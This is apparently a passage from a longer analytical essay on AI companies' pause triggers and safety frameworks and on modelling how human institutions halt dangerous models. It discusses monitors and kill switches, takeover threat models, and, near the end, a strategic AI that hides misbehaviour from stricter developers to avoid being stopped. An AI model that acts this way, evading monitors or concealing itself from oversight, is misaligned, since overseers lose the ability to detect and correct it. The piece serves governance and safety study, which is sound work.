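A company that is the only one bound by a trigger may also lose its lead without making anyone safer. To allow for this, OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may do so only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, it publicly admits the change, and its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and they warn that this could weaken standards across the industry.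 Each company could stay slightly safer than the least safe one even as that company became more dangerous.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs, and each higher level required stronger safeguards. Under the policy, if Anthropic's models became more capable than its safeguards allowed, it would pause training more powerful ones until the safeguards caught up.

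People who worried about AI takeover disagreed about the policy. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, defended it in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), partly because the policy gave clear conditions for stopping and restarting. Siméon Campos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, replied with *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023). He objected that Anthropic had never said how much risk it was willing to accept.

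The idea spread in May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul and agreed to publish thresholds beyond which the risks would be intolerable. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. But each company would choose its own thresholds and assess its own models.

Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks published by twelve companies, and all of them got below 25% on defining how much risk is tolerable. The thresholds often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable", without measurable criteria. OpenAI said in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) that it was still committed to the Seoul promises.

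Anthropic's policy was more precise than most, and it affected how the company acted. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one set of tests three days late, a trivial breach that nobody could have noticed under a vaguer rule. In May 2025 it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make biological or chemical weapons. This triggered the policy's requirement for stronger safeguards, and Anthropic met it without pausing, by releasing the model with Level 3 safeguards.

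About a week earlier, however, Anthropic had narrowed its Level 3 security standard, which no longer required the company to protect a model against theft by employees who already had access to the systems running it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research criticised the change. The change may have been reasonable, since stopping such employees is very hard, but it shows how a company can meet a trigger's terms by changing them.

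Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the original pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also publishes safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

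Anthropic's main reason was that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense to promise to stop alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also said that its tests often did not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold. And it doubted that one company could defend itself without a government's help against the best state-backed hackers, as the higher levels might require.

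Chris Painter of METR told Time that he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm.

I think the episode is better evidence of time inconsistency than of learning. Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, and anyone could have predicted that pausing alone would be expensive. It had hoped other companies and governments would follow its example. Other companies wrote their own frameworks, but governments did much less than it wanted. Anthropic did learn that the tests were ambiguous, though that could also be a reason to stop sooner.

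Anthropic has continued to delay models since dropping the pledge. It held back its Mythos model for four months and put off training its next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that it delayed full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones. So Anthropic has announced more delays in nine months of using its judgment than in more than two years under the pledge. This comparison is biased in favor of judgment, because the models of 2026 are far more dangerous and might have triggered the old pledge several times.

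### When OpenAI's trigger fired

OpenAI's framework has two thresholds. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development as well. For hacking, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. For AI research, one way a model can reach Critical is by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping this up for several months. When a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

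On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. Axios reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical, its first model at that level.

In practice, the "halt" was partial. By 18 August some of Astra's training and testing met OpenAI's new security requirements and continued, while a significant amount stayed paused. OpenAI was also writing the safeguards while the trigger was in force. In 2025 it had said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but in August 2026 it was still saying it needed to go beyond the framework.

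OpenAI would probably have slowed down even without the trigger, because the Hugging Face attack had happened a month earlier. But because the trigger was published, outsiders could see that the company had only slowed down, although the trigger required a halt.

### Where the judgment goes

A common objection to triggers is that they only move discretion from the decision to halt to decisions about what to measure, how to measure it, and whether the result counts.

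Suppose a company must stop if a model solves at least 50 out of 100 test problems, and that the model can solve 52% of such problems on average. By chance, it will solve fewer than 50 about 31% of the time. If the company runs the test three times and counts the lowest score, that score will be below 50 about 67% of the time. If it counts the highest score, the chance falls to about 3%. A company could publish the threshold, obey it, and still largely decide the outcome by choosing which score to count.

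OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers test scores when it applies the company's thresholds, but it also uses "holistic judgment". With Astra, OpenAI used this freedom to act cautiously, three weeks before it was sure. Anthropic also acted before it was sure with Opus 4. Under a strict rule that required proof, both companies would have acted later.

Defining the trigger could be harder still for the systems in takeover scenarios. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities, with new safeguards required at each step. Business Standard points out that there is no agreed way to measure how far a system exceeds those abilities. In September, OpenAI had said it wanted compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". Such approaches would at least make rivals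 stop together.

I don't think the objection defeats triggers. Whether a model has passed a test is a much narrower question than whether to give up a lead over China, so the person deciding has less room to rationalize the convenient answer. But whoever grades the test knows what the grade will lead to, so the benefit of a trigger depends heavily on whether someone independent can check the result.

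OpenAI took a step towards this on 16 November, when it signed agreements for staff from four outside groups, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its safety work from inside the company. But according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers think this falls far short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI says no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

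Apollo's terms, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* on thezvi, give an idea of how much outsiders will learn. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, but they can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. The assessors could well discover that a model is more dangerous than OpenAI thought, but the published terms don't let them declare that it has crossed a threshold.

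### Reviews, waits and a stop that needs no argument

Some newer rules fix when a judgment must be made but not what it must be. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages: research, use inside the company, and release. A model must pass a safety review to move from one to the next. This would have helped with Agent-4, because OpenBrain would have had to approve it before letting it run the company's research. But the review depends on how strict the reviewers are, and OpenAI says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" examine their conclusions.

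Under one of OpenAI's new rules, a model in training is stopped automatically if the monitoring system detects that it has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). The rule is fairly simple to apply because it is far easier to tell whether a model is online than whether it is dangerous.

Control Room, the system OpenAI built to stop research tasks, makes stopping the default. The Insider reports that any task in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case, and that the monitoring model can order a stop without waiting for a person. A stopped task may keep running, but CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that it can't get any more output from the model. OpenAI therefore doesn't have to rely on the task to shut itself down.

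Control Room's 35 seconds are a small part of the total delay. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of spotting worrying activity, and staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. An agent as fast as Agent-4 could do about 50 hours of thinking in that hour, and another half hour's worth while Control Room took effect. Letting the monitor order the stop removes most of the delay, but the company then depends on one AI to judge another, as OpenBrain depends on Agent-3 to judge Agent-4.

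OpenAI hasn't published independent tests of Control Room, or figures for how often it has stopped tasks or raised false alarms. By the standard of Rosenbacke and colleagues, a stop that nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". OpenAI could meet that standard fairly easily by letting its new assessors choose a task at random and watch someone stop it.

Anthropic waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help make future models more capable. This rule requires no evidence about the model. A fixed wait is hard to game, although somebody still has to decide which models advance the frontier and which research is about capabilities.

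Two weeks is short compared with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei himself recommends. Suppose a company takes 90 days to train each model and needs each one to build the next. Without a wait, it would produce about four generations a year. A 14-day wait would reduce that to three and a half, a 60-day wait to about two and a half, and a 90-day wait to two. The real effect would be smaller, because older models could keep working on the next one during the wait. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

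Even a short wait gives people time to examine a model before it starts to influence its successors. A 14-day wait would have given them that time before Agent-4 did its first two years' worth of research. Researchers in the slowdown ending need a few weeks to expose Agent-4, so two weeks might have been slightly too short.

| Rule | Who sets it | Who verifies it | Who can override or change it | Has it fired? |
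|---|---|---|---|---|
| American stock-exchange circuit breakers | Exchanges, with the regulator's approval | Anyone, from public prices | In practice nobody on the day | Yes, including four times in March 2020 |
| Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, which dropped it in February 2026 | Stronger safeguards in 2025, but no known pause |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Each company | Each company | Each company | No halt publicly attributed to them |
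| OpenAI's Critical threshold | OpenAI | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leaders | Yes, in August 2026 |
| OpenAI's reviews between stages | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | Nothing published |
| OpenAI's Control Room | OpenAI | OpenAI's staff or its monitoring model | OpenAI | In use, but no figures published |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | No known case yet |

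In every row about AI, a company can change its own rule, and Anthropic's narrower security standard and version 3.0 both took effect almost at once. Kydland and Prescott suggested that new rules for taxes and the money supply take effect only after a two-year delay, which would leave governments little room to rewrite a rule to escape it.

Two years is too long in AI, where a threshold can be out of date within months. But a company could apply stricter rules immediately and delay weaker ones for six months. If Anthropic had done this, its pledge to pause would have lasted until August 2026, and employees, customers and lawmakers would have had time to object. The delay would have had little effect on Anthropic unless it was about to cross one of its own thresholds, and in that case the pledge would have worked as intended.

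## Putting human decisions into a formal risk model

Suppose a law made AI companies wait six months before weakening any of their safety rules. Some companies would then halt AI models they would otherwise have kept running. Lawmakers would want a numerical estimate of how much this reduced the risk of an AI takeover. Engineers who work on nuclear reactors and spacecraft approach similar questions with risk models, which divide an accident into steps and give each step a probability.

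### Event trees and decision nodes

An event tree starts with one thing going wrong, such as a burst cooling pipe in a reactor, and branches wherever events could go either way. The first branch might be whether the emergency pumps start, and the next whether the operators respond correctly. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that sequence of events. If a pipe bursts once in a thousand years and the pumps fail one time in a hundred, the two happen together once in 100,000 years. A fault tree works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could produce it. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a 1975 American study of reactor safety was the first to use both methods on a large scale.

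Each branching point in an event tree is a chance node, an event whose probability the modeller supplies. An influence diagram can also contain decision nodes, each of which represents a choice by a person or institution. For each decision node, the modeller supplies the options, what the decider will know at the time, and a rule for choosing, such as a decision threshold.

A company with a threshold of 10% would halt after an alarm from the test in the earlier example, because an alarm there meant a 31% chance of danger. A modeller could represent this with a chance node in which the company always halts after an alarm. But if better training methods made dangerous models much rarer, an alarm might leave the chance of danger below 10%, and the company would carry on. A decision node would give this new answer without being changed, while the chance node would still have the company halting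 until somebody noticed and corrected it.

Usually only the person using the model gets a decision node, because she wants to know what to do. Other people's choices are chance events. A member of AI 2027's committee would model her own vote as a decision and the other nine as chance events. A lawmaker would model all ten votes as chance events, though a new law could change their probabilities.

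### One number for the human response

The best-known step-by-step estimate of takeover risk is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022). Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, estimated the probabilities of six steps, each assuming the earlier ones had happened. By 2070 it would be possible to build AI systems that can plan and understand their own situation (65%), and there would be strong incentives to build them (80%). Making them safe would be much harder than making them look useful (40%). Some would seek power in ways that did enormous damage (65%), this power-seeking would grow until nearly everyone had permanently lost power (40%), and that loss would be an existential catastrophe (95%). Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

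The second 40% estimate covers most of the human response. Carlsmith calls this response correction, and his discussion of it is much more detailed than the estimate. A laboratory that notices its AI opening a Bitcoin wallet can easily shut it down, but an AI that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers may be very hard to remove. He thinks correction might well be enough, but he doesn't rely on warnings to bring it about. For example, a developer that penalises lying may only teach its model to avoid lies that people would detect.

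The model combines all of this with the AI's capability in a single figure. Because the steps are multiplied together, halving that figure halves the total, as halving any of the others would. The arithmetic can't show whether a company should spend its money on a stronger board or on better tests.

Clarke and Martin, who wrote the 2021 framework, both went on to work on the *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022). It mapped the main disagreements about AI risk in software that can also hold probabilities. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (Martin, Chrisman and Englander, 2023) turned Carlsmith's steps into an interactive influence diagram. Users set a slider for each step, including one for the chance that the human response to a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI won't be enough to prevent a takeover. The diagram therefore treats the human response as a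 chance event.

Researchers who discussed the model at a workshop found the later steps hard to estimate. To get one number, they had to average over worlds where early warnings had led to a strong response, worlds where a dangerous AI arrived too fast for any response, and worlds where aligned AI was helping to defend people. The experts who reviewed Carlsmith's report also disagreed widely. Their median estimate of the total risk was about 9%, but a curve that Martin and colleagues fitted to their answers implies that one expert in ten would put it above 17%.

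Most of the newer quantitative models deal with people misusing AI. Researchers have since applied the method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), for example, to AI-assisted cyberattacks. Jackson and colleagues point out that cybersecurity has a widely used catalogue of the steps in an attack, and that nothing similar exists yet for loss of control.

*Dynamical models of AI governability* (2026), from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, does model loss of control. It tracks how much of the AI labour that builds new AI systems works against human oversight. That share starts at 5% and grows when well-behaved systems accidentally produce badly behaved successors. It shrinks when people or well-behaved AI systems find misbehaviour and fix it. On EleutherAI's central estimates, the share settles at about 25%, well above the 10% that the group treats as high risk.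 If accidents were half as common, it would stay just under 10%, while slightly more pessimistic assumptions lead to a takeover.

In this model, the human response is the constant speed at which people fix misbehaviour they have already documented. With the central setting and EleutherAI's estimate of how fast AI labour grows, a known problem takes nearly six months to fix on average. If people worked twice as fast, they would have fixed 72% of documented misbehaviour in the long run, instead of 56%.

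A real company's response time varies. OpenAI kept testing for weeks after a team found the agents' message board, but it responded to a clearer alert within hours.

EleutherAI also concludes that no single event decides whether people keep control, which seems to count against scenarios in which a committee's vote decides the outcome. But the model can't test this, because its equations allow only smooth change by design and because, as the group notes in its limitations, a rise in visible misbehaviour might lead people to move resources into safety, as a committee would by voting to halt.

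### How engineers count human error

Engineers have been estimating how often reactor operators make mistakes since the 1975 study, a practice they call human reliability analysis. One of their early discoveries was that mistakes come in groups. In 1983 Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote a handbook for the American nuclear regulator that includes rules for this. If a person makes a certain mistake with probability p, and a closely connected second person or action could repeat it, the handbook's rule for high dependence puts the chance of repetition at

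(1 + p) / 2

If p is 1%, two independent checks would both fail once in 10,000 times. Under this rule they both fail about once in 200.

In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a power station in Pennsylvania, the main water supply to the steam generators stopped, and the emergency supply couldn't get through because two valves that should have been open were closed. Staff had probably left both closed after the same test two days earlier. An event tree that gave each valve a separate small probability of being closed would have made this look almost impossible.

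The operators then reduced the emergency cooling because misleading instruments had convinced them that the reactor had too much water. Given what they believed, this was sensible. An overview co-written by the safety consultant John Wreathall describes how later methods better represent the conditions that lead people into unsafe actions. Papers for an advisory committee of the American nuclear regulator (NRC, 2004) include one on getting the necessary probabilities from experts.

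Misleading instruments and rushed maintenance have causes too, and these are often decisions by managers. Murphy and Paté-Cornell (1996), in *The SAM Framework*, argued that classical risk analysis concentrated on the physical system and left such causes out. SAM stands for system, actions and management. The analyst first works out which physical failures could cause an accident, then which actions by staff make those failures more likely, and finally which management decisions make those actions more likely. In symbols,

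P(accident | m) = Σ P(accident | a) × P(a | m)

where m is how the organisation is managed and the sum runs over the actions, a, that staff might take.

Suppose a part fails 1% of the time after a careful inspection and 5% of the time after a hasty one. If managers set a tight schedule and half the inspections are hasty, the part fails 3% of the time. A looser schedule that cuts hasty inspections to one in ten lowers the failure rate to 1.4%, without any change to the part.

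Modeling human decisions has produced useful results. In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell estimated in *Science* that more thorough design reviews could make steel offshore oil platforms substantially safer, for about a hundredth of the cost of getting the same improvement by adding steel. She and Paul Fischbeck also studied the space shuttle's heat-protection tiles. They estimated that about 15% of the tiles accounted for about 85% of the risk, and that better maintenance could reduce the chance of losing a shuttle to tile failure by about 70%. These are estimates from models, and nobody could fly the shuttle enough times to check the tile results. But an analyst who treated human error as a fixed background rate would have had no reason to compare better reviews with more steel.

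Paté-Cornell and Murphy wrote that the human errors behind severe accidents generally stem from management problems, drawing on the shuttle study, the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform and accidents in anaesthesia. The National Academies' *Overall Framework of Probabilistic Risk Analysis* adds that such errors can be a common cause of several failures at once. This matters for AI companies, where the same executive may make staff reluctant to report a problem and also decide whether to halt.

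### Four steps to a successful halt

Suppose a developer has a dangerous model. To stop it, evidence of the danger must appear, the evidence must reach someone who can order a halt, she must order one, and the halt must work. On average across developers, these steps succeed 70%, 60%, 50% and 80% of the time. Multiplying gives

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.168

or about 17%.

Now suppose there are two equally common kinds of institution. The better kind succeeds 90% of the time at every step. The worse kind succeeds 50%, 30%, 10% and 70% of the time at the four steps in order. The average success rate at each step is the same as before, but the chance of a successful halt is now 33%.

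| Step | Better institutions | Worse institutions | Average of the two | Average in cases that get this far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence appears | 90% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| It reaches the decider | 90% | 30% | 60% | 69% |
| She orders a halt | 90% | 10% | 50% | 78% |
| The halt works | 90% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| All four steps (product of the column) | 66% | 1% | 17% | 33% |

Nearly all the successful halts happen at the better institutions, which succeed 66% of the time, compared with 1% for the worse ones. The overall success rate is the average of the two, about a third. Multiplying the step averages gives a lower answer because it treats the steps as independent, when the quality of an institution affects all of them.

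Martin and colleagues give the general formula:

E[xy] = E[x] E[y] + cov(x, y)

E means the average, and cov, the covariance, measures how much x and y tend to be high or low together. For the first two steps, the product of the averages is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The covariance is 0.06, so the evidence appears and reaches the decider 48% of the time. Martin and colleagues say that the covariances between Carlsmith's steps are probably not zero, but their model leaves them out. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models assume independence and that this is rarely justified. They explain that modellers do it because a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be related.

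Multiplying the probabilities in an event tree gives the right answer if each one describes only the cases that reach that step, as the last column shows. Evidence that reaches a decider has usually done so at one of the better institutions, which are also the ones that act on it, so a halt follows 78% of the time instead of 50%. Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional in this way. But the average from a survey of randomly sampled boards would be the wrong figure to put into an event tree.

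The success rates of two steps can also vary in opposite directions across companies. A company that halts readily might hear fewer warnings, because its staff know that any report could stop their work for a month. If half of companies pass on 90% of warnings and act on 30% of those, and the other half pass on 30% and act on 90% of those, each step succeeds 60% of the time on average. Multiplying the averages suggests that 36% of warnings lead to action, but the true figure is 27%.

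### When one number is enough

A forecaster who already has a good estimate that a third of dangerous models will be halted doesn't need the table, because knowing how that third divides among boards, memos and off switches won't improve her forecast. Similarly, someone who wanted only Carlsmith's overall estimate wouldn't need his six steps.

The direct estimate may even be better than one built up from steps. In a LessWrong discussion under *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a commenter guessed that asking cybersecurity experts for the total risk from a new model would be more accurate than asking them about each step of an attack. Experts may account for connections between the steps without being able to list them. But they may also be relying on a vague impression, and their answers would be harder to check.

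A single probability for the human response can still mislead if that response is correlated with other parts of the risk model. Suppose the better institutions build a dangerous model 20% of the time and the worse ones 60%, for an average of 40%. Multiplying this by the correct average chance that a halt fails, 67%, gives a 27% risk of a dangerous model that nobody stops. The true risk is 33%, because the worse institutions build more of the dangerous models and hardly ever stop them.

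Using a single average for each step is most misleading when judging a remedy. Suppose a rule raises the chance that the worse institutions order a halt, once evidence reaches the decider, from 10% to 90%. The average for that step rises from 50% to 90%, and multiplying the averages gives a rise in successful halts from 17% to 30%. The actual rise is from 33% to 38%, because evidence reaches the decider only 15% of the time at the worse institutions.

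A rule that only improved the flow of evidence at the worse institutions, from 30% to 90%, would add one percentage point, because the people deciding there would ignore nearly all of it. Both rules together would raise the total to 47%, so a government that tried each separately might conclude that neither was worth having. A model needs separate steps for the human response to show this interaction, and it needs both kinds of institution to get the size of the effect right.

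### Where the numbers could come from

Jackson and colleagues divide the possible evidence into experiments, records of past incidents, and expert judgment. Each could help with some of the four steps.

A company can test whether evidence appears by deliberately building a misaligned model and asking people who don't know what is wrong with it to find out. In an experiment Anthropic published in 2025, three of four teams found the hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. But with only four teams, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

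A company could estimate how often warnings reach its board by planting alarming test results with randomly chosen teams and checking whether the board hears of each one within a week. Banks similarly test their staff with fake phishing emails. Tabletop exercises could suggest how often decision-makers would order a halt, and shutdown drills show whether a halt works on a model that isn't resisting. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends trying to estimate the chance that each of the most promising ways of controlling AI will succeed.

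Incident records have the advantage of showing what people did when real money and careers were at stake. OpenAI's timeline of the Hugging Face attack shows that three groups noticed signs of trouble and that no halt came before the damage, but nobody knows how many warnings the same channels handled successfully without making news. Companies also have reasons to report their successes and leave out their failures.

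Experts can fill the gaps, but few of them know both AI and how boards behave. The rules that would guide these decisions also often don't exist, which makes the decisions harder to predict. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. An expert who gives a 40% chance that a government would step in is partly guessing what rule it will have when the incident happens.

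Some researchers have used language models instead of experts to produce estimates, because the models are cheap and don't tire. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, since the models are the same kind of system as those being assessed. They would be an especially poor choice for estimating the chance that a board would detect a deceptive AI.

The four steps also leave out what happens after a halt fails. Gruetzemacher (2026) says there is very little work on what to do once an AI is operating outside human control, and proposes plans for containing it. If such plans worked in one in ten failed cases, the chance of stopping the AI in the example would rise from 33% to 40%.

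### An AI that expects the halt

Unlike a burst pipe, an AI system might know a good deal about its developer and could change its behaviour accordingly. Carlsmith expects more capable systems to be better at predicting which attempts to gain power people would detect and correct, so warnings may become rarer as AI improves.

With a strategic AI, the chance that evidence appears depends on what the AI expects the board to do with it. An ordinary event tree can't represent this, because it sets that chance near the beginning and keeps it the same whatever the modeller assumes about the board.

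In the example, evidence leads to a successful halt 73% of the time at the better institutions and 2% of the time at the worse ones. An AI that could tell them apart would have a strong reason to hide at the better institutions and little reason to hide at the worse ones. If hiding reduced the chance of evidence at the better institutions from 90% to 30%, the chance of a successful halt there would fall from 66% to 22%, and the overall chance from 33% to 11%.

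Good institutions still stop the AI about twenty times as often as the worse ones do, and an AI that must behave well to avoid detection may do less damage in the meantime. But a modeller who measured how often evidence appears at careless companies and assumed the same rate at a stricter one would be too optimistic about the stricter company.

The natural way to represent a strategic AI is to give it its own decision node. In a multi-agent influence diagram, which the computer scientists Daphne Koller and Brian Milch developed in the early 2000s, each player has its own choices, information and goals. The modeller then looks for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only its own. This requires knowing the AI's goals, but a developer who knew them would have little need for the model.

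As a compromise, EleutherAI's model has badly behaved AI systems produce new ways to evade monitoring at a steady rate, without adjusting to how people respond. Jackson and colleagues suggest either simulating many interacting agents or using simple models and replacing them often as people and AI systems change their tactics. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) suggests network models that, unlike standard Bayesian networks (diagrams of how probabilities depend on each other), can include feedback loops.

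### False precision

The 33% figure looks more precise than anyone's knowledge of AI companies justifies. In the version with four averages, the true answer would be 8% if every estimate were ten percentage points too high, and 30% if every estimate were ten points too low. Breaking a vague judgment into four vague ones doesn't make it more precise. Participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper worried that when evidence is poor, a more detailed risk model gives a false sense of accuracy.

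The way a modeller frames the question can change the apparent answer. When Martin and colleagues allowed for increasing uncertainty about Carlsmith's six estimates, the median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%. If they had instead modelled six things that must go right for humanity to survive, more uncertainty would have made the risk look higher. They explain that this is an illusion caused by looking at the median, since the average risk hardly changes. But a reader who saw only one of the two medians could easily mistake it for a real finding about the risk.

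Modellers may also underestimate how much others will do to prevent a disaster, a tendency Martin and colleagues describe as sleepwalk bias. A writer who warns of what will happen if nobody acts can end up treating the warning as a forecast. This would make the estimate of the human response too pessimistic, and the mistake would be especially likely if a modeller assigned that response a single number without thinking about who would respond.

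EleutherAI argues that loss of control can be usefully modelled despite its complexity, because simple models of epidemics and bank failures have helped people find out which variables matter. Martin and colleagues describe how a model of what to do with disused oil rigs off California helped 20 of 22 organisations agree on a plan after decades of dispute. With a formal model, people who disagree about the total risk can at least find out which step they disagree about.

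Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models and looking for conclusions they share, especially about which remedies work best. In the four-step example, suppose each remedy raises the average for one step by ten percentage points, entirely by improving the worse institutions. In both versions of the example, making deciders more likely to order a halt helps most, followed by getting evidence to them, producing more evidence, and making halts more reliable. The best remedy improves the result by 3.4 percentage points if you multiply the averages, but by only about one point if you allow for two kinds of institution. A strategic AI could change the ranking, because the top remedy gives it the most reason to hide.
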